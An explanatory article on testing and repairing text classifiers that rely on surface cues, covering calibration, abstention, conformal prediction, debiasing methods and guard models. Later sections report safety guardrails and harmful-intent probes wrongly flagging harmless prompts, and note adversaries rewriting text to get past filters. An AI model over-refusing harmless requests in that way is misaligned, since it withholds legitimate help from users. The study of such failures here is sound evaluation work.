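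**Agreement among repeated samples** is the share of runs that give the most common label, with the temperature high enough for the answers to vary. It describes a single text, unlike a flip rate, which describes a collection. Ten runs give a rough estimate, since a true share of 70% will often come out as 50% or 90%. If the model answers with a single label word at a temperature of 1, the shares only approximate the label probabilities and take more computation than reading those probabilities directly. Repeated samples add more information when the model reasons before it answers, because its reasoning can differ between runs.

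**Label changes among neighbouring texts** show how fragile a label is. Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, define two measures. Boundary Status is the number of other labels that occur among a text's neighbours. Neighbor Similarity depends on the share *s* of neighbours with the same label as the text, and their definition works out as

NS = 1 − √(1 − √s)

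It is 1 if all the neighbours have the same label and 0 if none do. If the model gives 16 of 20 label-preserving edits of an email the same label as the original, *s* is 0.8 and NS is about 0.68.

Karr and Ruane worked with strings of DNA rather than text. Their classifiers had to decide which of three viruses a string of 101 bases came from, and two strings were neighbours if they differed in one base. They warn that certainty doesn't guarantee correctness, since neighbours can all have the same wrong label. When they corrupted the training data badly enough, all four of their classifiers assigned almost every string to the same virus, so neighbours nearly always had the same label and the classifiers nearly always agreed with each other.

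### Calibration error

A sorter is well calibrated if, among the mails it labels with 80% confidence, about 80% of the labels are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises how far a sorter is from this. The tester groups the mails by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here *n_b* is the number of mails in group *b*, *N* is the total number of mails, *acc_b* is the group's share of correct labels and *conf_b* is its average confidence. The table divides the shop's 1,000 mails into invented groups. The sorter labelled 940 of the mails correctly.

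| Confidence | Mails | Average confidence | Correct labels | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 50 | 60% | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 70–90% | 150 | 80% | 129 | 86% | 6 points |
| 90–100% | 800 | 98% | 776 | 97% | 1 point |

The ECE is 0.05 × 10 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.80 × 1 = 2.2 percentage points, which looks excellent.

But the 24 errors in the top group could be the 24 mails from satisfied customers that the sorter marked as complaints because they contained "complain". If the sorter was 98% confident about all 30 mails of this kind and got 6 right, its calibration error on them is 78 points. They make up only 3% of the mail, so they barely affect the overall figure.

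A low ECE doesn't show that a model's confidence helps find its errors. A sorter that was right 94% of the time and reported 94% confidence for every email would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone find the errors. ECE also depends on how predictions are grouped by confidence. Li and Chen cite *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska and colleagues, 2026) for documenting how easily people misread such estimates.

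Majority votes can also make a sorter look underconfident on boundary cases. If six out of ten readers would call each of 100 mails a complaint, a sorter that labels each one "complaint" with 60% confidence matches the readers perfectly. But if the answer key records the majority label, all 100 answers are correct, and the sorter appears to be underconfident by 40 percentage points. If the key instead records the label of one randomly chosen reader per mail, about 60 answers are correct and the gap disappears. So the shop shouldn't reduce readers' labels to a majority vote before it measures calibration on contested mails.

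Asking the same model again can improve calibration without making its labels much more accurate. When Li and Chen ran their models a second time with the labels in a different order and combined the results, calibration error fell by 67%. Even with 32 passes, accuracy rose by only 1.2 points overall.

### When an ambiguous text looks certain

Goloburda and colleagues tested whether confidence signals still work when the uncertainty comes from the question itself. They built 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single correct answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," has several correct answers, and any one of them is acceptable. The third leaves out a detail needed to answer it, so the only correct response is to ask for clarification.

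They ran 16 methods on five models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1. For each method, they discarded the answers it rated most uncertain first and measured how much better the remaining answers were. The score is 1 if the order of discarding is the best possible and 0 if it is no better than chance. The table shows four of the methods, averaged over the models.

| Signal | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three types |
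|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic density (combines probability and agreement) | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |

Every method did worse when uncertainty had sources other than the model's ignorance, but the errors went in opposite directions. If a question has four equally good answers, a model that knows them all may give each a probability of 0.25. A blind guess among four options would look the same, so the signals make the model seem more uncertain than it is.

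The signals understated uncertainty on ambiguous questions. The models almost never asked for clarification. They answered as though only one reading were possible, and repeated samples often settled on the same reading. As a result, ambiguous questions received lower uncertainty scores than questions the models answered wrongly, which Goloburda and colleagues describe as ambiguity deflating the scores. This comparison doesn't show that ambiguous questions scored as low as clear ones the models answered correctly.

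The study covers question answering and leaves out reasoning models. A sorter is probably at least as prone to the same failure, because its prompt usually requires one of the permitted labels, so it cannot ask for clarification. The shop could add a label for emails that lack the necessary information and check whether the sorter uses it on "Where is my parcel?"

Linzmayer and colleagues found a similar mismatch with newer models. They pooled up to 15 answers per case from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 91.2% of the 217 ambiguous cases, more than half of the answers gave the same level. The physicians' ratings were about as concentrated in only 8.3% of these cases. The 8.3% figure is low partly because cases were classed as ambiguous when the physicians disagreed. But the 91.2% figure shows that even repeated sampling from three different models usually doesn't reveal that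 a case would divide a panel.

A model's explanation may be more informative than its label. Linzmayer and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings and asked it what the disagreement depended on. An independent physician rated its answers for 20 strongly contested cases 4.75 out of 5 on average, but agreed with its choice of level in only 10. For example, both said the key question about a patient with unequal pupils after a head injury was whether the difference was new, but the physician chose the emergency department and the model chose home.

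One physician and 20 cases are weak evidence. Linzmayer and colleagues had also told the model that there was disagreement. When they showed it invented disagreement about 40 cases on which the real panel had been unanimous, it chose the wrong level in 8. The shop may still find it useful to ask the sorter what information would settle how to sort an email, as long as a person makes the decision.

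### Which defensible label does the model choose?

Another 170 cases in AcuityBench have two adjacent correct levels. Ten of the twelve models tested chose a correct level in 84% to 91% of these cases, and the other two did so in 83% and 74%. For six of the models, the table shows the share of these correct answers that chose the more urgent level.

| Model | Chose a defensible level | Chose the more urgent of the two |
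|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.2% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 42.6% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because "24 to 48 hours" is one of the two correct levels in 139 of the 170 cases. A program that always gave this answer would score 82%. Llama 3.3 came close to doing that. It was right in all the cases between "24 to 48 hours" and "emergency", but in only 13% of those between "home" and "within weeks".

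Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini stayed within the defensible range almost equally often, but the second column shows that Gemini chose the more urgent level in about 108 cases and GPT-5-mini in about 55. Accuracy doesn't measure this difference because both choices were defensible, yet the two models would send very different numbers of people to the emergency department. Similarly, two sorters with identical scores could produce quite different complaint counts if one labels most boundary cases "complaint" and the other labels most of them "other". The shop should therefore count how its sorter labels boundary cases, and decide in the codebook how it wants them labeled.

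### A biased flip or a contested event?

When a small change of wording flips a label, the cause may be a surface cue, or the text may have been so close to the boundary that almost any change would flip it. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tried to distinguish these causes using reports of political violence in Nigeria and Cameroon. The reports came from ACLED, a project whose trained coders assign each event to a category such as "battle" or "violence against civilians". Muki and Owolabi inserted loaded phrases such as "unprovoked" and counted how often the label changed in four small general-purpose models and two models with extra training on African conflict events.

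They took two precautions. First, they made neutral edits, such as "said" to "stated" or "Monday" to "Tuesday", to find out how often labels change for no good reason. Second, they gave each event an ambiguity score between 0 and 1 and ran the test only on events that scored below 0.3. The score has four parts:

- how much the models' labels differ from one another (35%)
- how low the models' confidence is (25%)
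- how much their confidence varies (20%)
- whether the wording matches patterns typical of disputes between "battle" and "violence against civilians" (20%)

In Nigeria, neutral edits changed 4.4% of the labels, while "unprovoked" changed 21.1% and "using excessive force" changed 19.3%, differences far too large to be due to chance. In Cameroon, neutral edits changed 12.2%, and the same two phrases changed 16.7% and 14.9%, which is not clearly more. Without the neutral edits for comparison, the Cameroon results would have looked like strong evidence of bias.

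The study's most striking figure, a 66.7% flip rate for "violating human rights" in Cameroon, is based on six results, apparently from running one event through six models. Its 95% confidence interval is 22% to 96%.

The ambiguity score has a more basic weakness, because 80% of it comes from the models' own behaviour. If all the models confidently agree on an event, the first three parts are close to zero and the total can't be much above 0.2. The event then counts as clear, even if human coders might disagree strongly about it. As the medical cases showed, models often agree confidently when experts disagree. The opposite error can occur if a surface cue affects only some of the models, because their labels then differ, the score rises, and the event may drop out of the test for bias.

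Some of the inserted phrases may also be relevant to the label. For example, whether an attack was unprovoked can affect whether a coder labels it a battle. One of the specially trained models, AfroConfliBERT, didn't change any of its labels for Cameroon under any kind of edit. This could mean that the phrases were irrelevant, or that the model ignores small changes even when they matter.

As with the contrast pairs, several people could settle much of this by labeling the original mail, the version with the loaded phrase and a version with a neutral edit without knowing which is which. If they give all three the same label and the sorter changes its label only for the loaded phrase, the flip is clearly a fault.

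### Letting the sorter abstain

Abstention means the sorter labels only the mails it is confident about and passes the rest to a person or a slower check. The shop chooses a confidence threshold by trying several on mails whose labels it already knows. The table uses the 1,000 mails from the calibration example, plus another invented threshold at 99%.

| Minimum confidence | Share of mails answered | Errors among them | Error rate |
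|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 60 | 6.0% |
| 70% | 95% | 45 | 4.7% |
| 90% | 80% | 24 | 3.0% |
| 99% | 50% | 22 | 4.4% |

Plotting the error rate against the share of inputs the model answers shows how many more inputs it must leave unanswered for each gain in accuracy. With a threshold of 90%, employees have to read 200 of the 1,000 emails, and they find 36 errors among them. If they label all 200 correctly, 24 errors remain, or 2.4% of the 1,000.

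With a threshold of 99%, employees read 300 more mails but find only 2 more errors, and the error rate among the answered mails rises. The model made most of the remaining errors with high confidence, for example on mails from satisfied customers who wrote "complain". Abstention works well for mails near the model's own boundary but does little for lookalikes the model places far from it.

The error rates at high thresholds depend on very few errors. For 24 errors in 800 mails, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0% to 4.4%, so in a real test the rise from 3.0% to 4.4% could be chance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in an informal search, fewer than half of the psychology articles giving such performance figures for language models included any measure of uncertainty. It lists rare categories, near-perfect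 scores and several texts by the same author as common sources of difficulty, and all three apply to the shop's mail. The shop should also check its chosen threshold on a second set of mails, because the best threshold on one set is partly due to luck.

The slower check can be a larger model. Li and Chen got better accuracy at the same cost by sending the texts the small model labelled with least confidence to a larger model than by running the small one again. On news topics, the smallest of their three models scored 88.8% and the largest 89.2%. Passing on only the low-confidence texts reached 91.0%, at 1.63 times the cost of using the small model alone. On a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 94.8%, but the cost was 6.8 times as high because the small model's confidence was so often low. These are the best results from a range of settings, so a buyer should expect somewhat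 less. A larger model is also of little use when the text itself is ambiguous, and those mails need a person or a better rule.

### Conformal prediction

A classifier can return a set of labels instead of abstaining. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing these sets so that they contain the correct label at a stated rate, called the coverage. It doesn't require the model's probabilities to be well calibrated.

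Suppose a clinic sorts messages into the four levels of urgency and accepts an error rate of 10%. It proceeds as follows:

1. Collect 500 messages with known correct levels that the model hasn't seen in training.
2. Give each message a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct level. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 451st smallest as the threshold.
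4. For a new message, return every level whose score, calculated in the same way, is no higher than the threshold.

If the 451st score is 0.70, the set contains every level with a probability of at least 0.30. A message with probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.55 and 0.35 gets the two most urgent levels, and a physician might also have marked both. A message with a probability of 0.90 for one level gets only that level.

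Using the 451st lowest score as the threshold gives the set a just over 90% chance of containing the correct level, if the new message is the same kind as the other 500. The score of its correct level is then equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is among the lowest 451 is 451 / 501. For *n* messages and an allowed error rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, which rounds up to 451.

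The shop needs a stricter error rate for its two labels. Its sorter is right 94% of the time, so about 470 of the 500 correct labels have a probability above 0.5 and a score below 0.5. The threshold, the 451st score, is therefore below 0.5, which means no mail can get both labels and some may get none. With an allowed error rate of 2%, the threshold is the 491st score. That score comes from a mail the sorter got wrong, so it is above 0.5, and close calls like the Thursday mail can get both labels.

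Coverage is an average over all mail. A rate of 90% allows the sets to be wrong for all 30 mails that contain "complain" but aren't complaints, since they make up only 3% of the total. The shop could calibrate separately on mails that contain the word, but it would need enough of them. The guarantee also depends on the labels used for calibration. If one randomly chosen reader labelled each mail, the sets cover the label such a reader would give, which is a sensible target for contested mails.

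The ranking argument requires the calibration mails and the new mail to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from an unchanging stream of mail meet this requirement, but new lookalikes violate it. Suppose the shop starts a campaign with the slogan "Nothing to complain about", and 5% of next month's mail comes from happy customers quoting it. If the sets contain the correct label for only 20% of those mails and 90% of the rest, overall coverage falls to 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20% = 86.5%. This drop isn't visible in the sets themselves, because the sorter may be just as confident as before. To notice it, the shop would have to label a fresh random sample, and a sample of 100 mails would contain only about five of the new kind.

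People trying to get past a filter violate the assumption more severely. A fraudster who rewrites a message until the filter accepts it is selecting for a misleading score, so the message's rank is no longer random.

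## Reducing reliance on surface cues

Passing doubtful emails to a person does not change the sorter, and it misses the lookalikes that the sorter mislabels with high confidence. To correct those errors, the shop has to change the sorter or its instructions, and the right change depends on what the tests found.

| What the tests found | Repair | What the shop needs |
|---|---|---|
| Two employees apply the codebook properly and still disagree | Add a rule to the codebook | A new prompt, plus corrected labels if the sorter is fine-tuned or retrieves examples |
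| A cue and a label go together in the training mails | Revise or rebalance the training mails | Labelled mails and a model it can train |
| Editing out a cue changes the sorter's answer | Retrain on balanced groups, with a cue-only model, or on matched pairs | Labelled mails and usually the model's weights |
| Informed readers can't settle the label | Add an "unclear" label or pass the mail to a person | Staff time |

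If the shop rents a commercial model that it can't train, it can change only the prompt and the text it sends. A better prompt corrects some errors and introduces others, as the rescue and corruption rates showed.

Repairing a fault that no test has shown can do damage. Ravuru and Srivastava tried to remove the influence of praise words such as "superb" from a BERT model for film reviews, although their edits had shown no reliance on those words. Retraining on balanced groups barely changed its accuracy (91.9%, against 92.1% before). But LEACE, a method that erases the directions in a model's activations that encode a cue, reduced it to 72.2%. Erasing the influence of those words probably removed part of the meaning as well. (This was a single training run.)

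### Training on revised texts

A training set built from revised texts like those of Kaushik and colleagues contains each original and its revision, which have opposite labels but share most of their wording.

In the shop's 1,000 mails, "still" occurred in 30 complaints and 90 other mails. Suppose an employee revises every mail so that the opposite label applies, but leaves each "still" in place. The 30 complaints become other mails, and the 90 other mails become complaints. The originals and revisions together include 240 mails with "still", half of them complaints. Half of the mails without "still" are complaints too, so the word no longer helps predict the label, and the sorter has to use whatever the employee changed.

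Complaints also make up 50% of the combined set but 10% of the real mail, so a sorter trained on that set may mark too many messages as complaints until the shop adjusts its cut-off.

How well the method works depends heavily on which changes the editors make. Ravuru and Srivastava cite *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) for the finding that the benefit varies with the type of edit. Edits that cover too few features can fail to help. If the employee turns every complaint into a satisfied mail by deleting "not", the sorter can learn to rely on "not" and ignore missed delivery dates. BERT did something similar after training on HANS-style examples.

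Revised texts can also introduce new cues, such as the words "great" and "best", which Kaushik and colleagues' workers often inserted. Partly for this reason, Ravuru and Srivastava used their edited texts only for testing.

### Balancing groups by cue and label

The shop can also reduce the link between "still" and complaints without writing any new mails. One way is Deep Feature Reweighting, a method that Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson published in 2023. Ravuru and Srivastava's version works like this:

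1. Sort the training mails into groups by label and by whether they contain the cue. For "still", the groups have 30, 90, 70 and 810 mails.
2. Draw the same number from each group, here 30.
3. Do the same for every other cue the sorter relies on, and pool the mails without duplicates.
4. Keep the language model fixed and retrain only the classification head on the pooled mails.

For a single cue, this uses only 120 of the 1,000 mails. The shop could instead keep them all and weight the groups equally, so that each mail in the smallest group counts 27 times as much as one in the largest. Either way, a few wrong labels among the 30 mails in the smallest group would do a lot of harm.

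The original method needed people to record which texts contained the cue. UNMASK already has a line of code for each cue, so it can form the groups automatically, though it still needs the ordinary labels.

### Training with a cue-only model

A cue-only model is a small classifier that sees nothing but the cues. The shop would train it to predict complaints from a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether a mail contains "complain", and then use it while training the main sorter:

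1. Give each training mail to both models.
2. Multiply their probabilities for each label, and divide by the sum so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate the loss from this combined probability, but adjust only the main sorter.
4. After training, discard the cue-only model.

In symbols, the combined probability is

P(c) = p_main(c) × p_cue(c) / (sum of the same product over all labels)

Suppose the cue-only model gives "complaint" a probability of 0.9 for any mail that contains "complain", and the main sorter starts at 0.5. The combined probability of the right label is then 0.9 for "I must complain" and 0.1 for "I can't complain". With the usual loss, the adjustment to the main sorter's scores is proportional to one minus this probability, so the second mail changes those scores nine times as much as the first. For the second mail, the main sorter has to give "other" a probability above 0.9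 before the combined model favours that label.

Researchers call this a product of experts. It assumes that the cue-only model captures the shortcut and little else. If the cues are also part of the meaning, the main sorter learns too little from the emails where those cues point to the right label.

### UNMASK's results

Ravuru and Srivastava compared these repairs on natural language inference and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. For CivilComments they report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model labels worst. There are 16 groups, because toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight identities, such as a religion or race, are counted separately. A model that labels many harmless comments about one religion as toxic can still have high average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy would be low.

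The table gives averages over three training runs, in percent. The last method also weights the groups formed by cue and label.

| Training method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | Worst group, BERT | Worst group, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.41 | 74.48 | 58.97 | 55.66 |
| Balanced groups, classification head only | no gain | no gain | 71.84 | 72.12 |
| Balanced groups, whole model | 56.84 | 76.73 | 67.03 | 71.78 |
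| Cue-only model | 63.84 | 78.01 | 65.96 | 64.88 |
| Cue-only model with group weights | 64.99 | 78.56 | 64.66 | 61.81 |

Different methods worked best on the two tasks. Retraining only the classification head raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by almost 13 points but didn't help on HANS. The weighted cue-only model raised BERT's HANS accuracy by 12.58 points but gave the smallest improvement on CivilComments.

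Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that this comes from how the models encode the cues. In the inference task, the cues are patterns spread over three labels, and a new classification head can't separate them if the fixed underlying model doesn't. In CivilComments, the underlying model already separates toxic from non-toxic comments fairly well, so the new head only has to stop treating mentions of a group as evidence of toxicity.

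On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts give the wrong answer, BERT's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 55.5% for lexical overlap, from 5.3% to 34.7% for constituents, and from 1.4% to 19.3% for subsequences. Guessing would give 50%, so only the lexical overlap result was better than chance, and it varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points. On CivilComments, improving BERT's worst-group accuracy lowered its average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%.

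A repair can reduce the measured reliance on a cue without improving the labels. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated their edits on repaired BERT models, apparently on the inference task, and measured how much removing a cue still changed the probability. Retraining the head reduced this effect by 62% and the cue-only model reduced it by 52%, but only the second repair clearly improved results on HANS. Retraining the head also lowered accuracy on neutral inference pairs with a negation, the hardest group in that task, from 62.1% to 37.9%. That group has only 87 pairs, but the drop is too large to ignore.

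The list of cues affects which errors remain. Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK's list, which covers six of the eight identities, with a simpler list of the ten single words most strongly linked to toxicity, all of them insults. With the cue-only method, UNMASK's list led the model to wrongly flag fewer non-toxic comments about each of the eight identities, but also to miss more toxic ones. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with UNMASK's list and 69.3% with the insult list.

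### Hiding or replacing names

In relation extraction, the most direct fix is to mask the names. "Steve Jobs founded Apple" becomes something like "[person] founded [organisation]", so the system can't rely on associations it learned with either name. A related approach substitutes other names during training.

*A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction* (Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) compares these repairs with one that blurs names instead of removing them. The system represents each word as a list of numbers, and it averages a name's numbers with a random draw whose centre and spread it has learned. Training penalises draws that reveal much about the particular name. The table gives F1 scores for LUKE on general news (TACRED) and biomedical texts (BioRED), with the original names and with replaced ones.

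| Method | TACRED | BioRED |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.1 → 63.8 | 56.9 → 51.8 |
| Masked names | 63.6 → 61.7 | 53.2 → 40.2 |
| Substituted names | 66.6 → 60.3 | 56.2 → 46.7 |
| Blurred names | 70.4 → 66.5 | 61.2 → 58.7 |

Masking and substitution scored below ordinary training in every comparison across two models and three datasets, even on texts with replaced names, though several differences were small. Mensah and colleagues conclude that a system needs some information about the names. For instance, a sentence that mentions three people is hard to follow when each name is replaced with "[person]".

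With masking, the choice of names in the test also shouldn't affect the system's score, so its drop from 53.2 to 40.2 on BioRED is odd. Either the names were visible during testing or the edited texts differed in some other way, which makes the result weaker evidence against masking than it looks.

He and colleagues got much better results from replacement by keeping the original sentences. Their method, MixDebias, pairs each training sentence with a copy that has other names of the same type, and penalises the model for giving the two different probabilities. The penalty is the average of two Kullback–Leibler divergences:

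½ × [Σ P log(P / Q) + Σ Q log(Q / P)]

Here P and Q are the probabilities for the original and the copy, and each sum runs over all relations. If the model gives "founder" 0.9 with the original names and 0.6 with the new ones, and the same other relation gets the rest both times, the penalty is about 0.27. It is zero if the probabilities are the same.

On DREB, the test with deliberately unhelpful names, MixDebias raised LUKE's F1 from 44.4 to 62.4 on TACRED and from 39.4 to 77.7 on Re-TACRED. It lowered F1 by about one point on the original sentences. Combining LUKE with a model given only the names worked far less well. On TACRED, this raised F1 by 3.2 points on DREB but lowered it by 7.5 on the original sentences.

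MixDebias also gives less weight to sentences where the names seem to add most to the model's confidence, so pairing may not explain the whole gain. But pairing requires only a list of names grouped by type, and the shop could use the same idea to stop a sorter from relying on who sent a message.

### Paired training for probes

*The Illusion of Intent* proposes a similar fix for probes that detect malicious requests. It trains them on pairs of harmless and malicious requests that share vocabulary, so the probes can't tell the two apart by counting alarming words. The paper reports a substantial improvement on such pairs but describes the experiment as a pilot study.

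Using the same vocabulary in both requests of a pair removes only one kind of cue, since the probes that Wang and colleagues tested also wrongly relied on phrasing. If every malicious request starts with "How to" and every harmless one is a statement, a probe can still separate them by phrasing alone. The requests in each pair therefore need the same phrasing too.

Another approach changes how a probe combines the scores of individual tokens. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* describes a probe that uses more of the surrounding context instead of relying on a few alarming words. This can also reduce misses, because a probe that concentrates on a few keywords gives low scores to other informative words. Most of the probes in that study still flagged harmless discussions of strategy in a game.

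The evidence for training on shared vocabulary is mixed. Tsatsos tested probes trained this way on new data and concludes that they "only partly" detect something beyond the words. A cut-off chosen on one dataset also didn't transfer to another, so anyone who retrains a probe has to reset its cut-off on their own data.

### Reasoning before the label

Asking a model to reason step by step is the easiest fix to try because it requires only a prompt, but it doesn't reliably improve labelling. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared seven ways of prompting, from a direct answer to several forms of reasoning, across ten models and five ordinary classification datasets. Reasoning helped only in some cases, and its benefit depended partly on how subjective the task was.

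A filter can become more accurate overall and still flag too many harmless texts. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning improved the overall accuracy of safety classification, but with a false positive rate of 15.3%. On harmless texts that the model wrongly flagged, its probability for "unsafe" rose steadily to near certainty as it reasoned. If correct and incorrect flags both have a probability near 1, raising the cut-off can't separate them, so a strict limit on false positives greatly reduces recall.

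These studies don't test lookalikes separately. Reasoning might help more on lookalikes than on ordinary texts, but a model could also start from the word "complain" and find reasons for the wrong label.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, try to prevent this with a guard model called ARBITER that argues for both labels. For "How do I kill the app's background process?", it would work in three steps:

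1. Write the strongest case that the request is safe, for example that the customer wants to stop a program.
2. Write the strongest case that it is unsafe, for example that "kill" refers to violence.
3. Compare the two cases, choose the better-supported one, and give a label. If the label is "unsafe", also quote the words that justify it.

ARBITER is a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The same Llama model wrote the arguments for its training data. On XSTest, ARBITER wrongly flagged 12 of the 250 harmless questions (4.8%) and missed 6 of the 200 unsafe ones (3%). Llama Guard 4 missed 22.5% of the unsafe questions.

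It is less clear that arguing for both labels caused the good result, because the study didn't report XSTest results for a version without reasoning. On three other datasets, adding reasoning with ordinary training lowered F1 in 17 of 18 comparisons. Ordinary training averages the loss over every token, so the long arguments count for much more than the one word that gives the label. ARBITER's training averages the loss separately for the arguments, the label and the other parts of the output, and gives the label ten times the weight of the arguments.

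With this change, ARBITER beat the version without reasoning in 8 of 9 comparisons. But the version without reasoning was trained in the ordinary way, so the better loss function may explain much of the gain. With the training data used in the XSTest version, ARBITER scored only 0.2 and 0.9 points higher on two datasets, and 3.2 points lower on the third.

Results on XSTest are also a weak guide to false positives on other datasets. The same version of ARBITER wrongly flagged 38.45% of the safe prompts in another dataset, AEGIS2.0, while a version trained on AEGIS2.0 flagged 13.48%. The datasets may use different definitions of "unsafe", in which case the model needs a different definition more than it needs better reasoning.

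The written arguments don't always reliably explain the model's label either. Two people checked 200 examples and found that the comparison in the third step conflicted with the final label in about 15% of them.

ARBITER also took ten times as long as the version without reasoning. Its successor, LR-Guard, replaces the written arguments with 32 special tokens that the model processes in one pass. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, report that LR-Guard is 19.4 times faster than ARBITER when processing one prompt at a time. On XSTest, LR-Guard wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless questions and missed 4.50% of the unsafe ones. It had two fewer false positives and three more misses than ARBITER, a difference too small to rank them.

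### Retesting the mail sorter

Before repairing anything, the shop should set aside some of its contrast pairs and use only the others to find faults. It should then make one repair at a time so it knows which change helped.

After each repair, the shop reruns the held-out pairs. Suppose pair consistency on 100 pairs rises from 72% to 84%, because 16 pairs that failed now pass and 4 that passed now fail. McNemar's test gives (16 − 4)² / (16 + 4) = 7.2, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the improvement is probably real. The 4 new failures are still worth reading, since they may share a cause.

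The shop then checks for the opposite error. A sorter trained to ignore "complain" may get "I can't complain" right but start to miss "I must complain". In the earlier count, the sorter wrongly marked 24 satisfied mails that contained "complain" and missed 20 real complaints. If the repair reduces the 24 to 6 but increases the 20 to 35, and the other 16 errors stay the same, total errors fall from 60 to 57. Accuracy rises from 94.0% to 94.3%, but recall falls from 80% to 65%. A shop that worries more about unanswered complaints than about wasted staff time should reject this repair.

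To catch such changes, the shop needs to test the retrained sorter on the control edits and a fresh random sample of ordinary mail, as well as on the pairs. It also has to choose its confidence threshold again, because retraining can change the sorter's probabilities even where the labels stay the same.

Once the shop has used the held-out failures to improve the sorter, those pairs are no longer held out. The sorter may have learned only those cases, so a perfect score on them doesn't show how well it sorts other mail. The shop can keep the old pairs to check whether a later change breaks something, but it needs new ones to measure the next repair. The new pairs should come from recent mail, use different wording, and preferably have a different writer.
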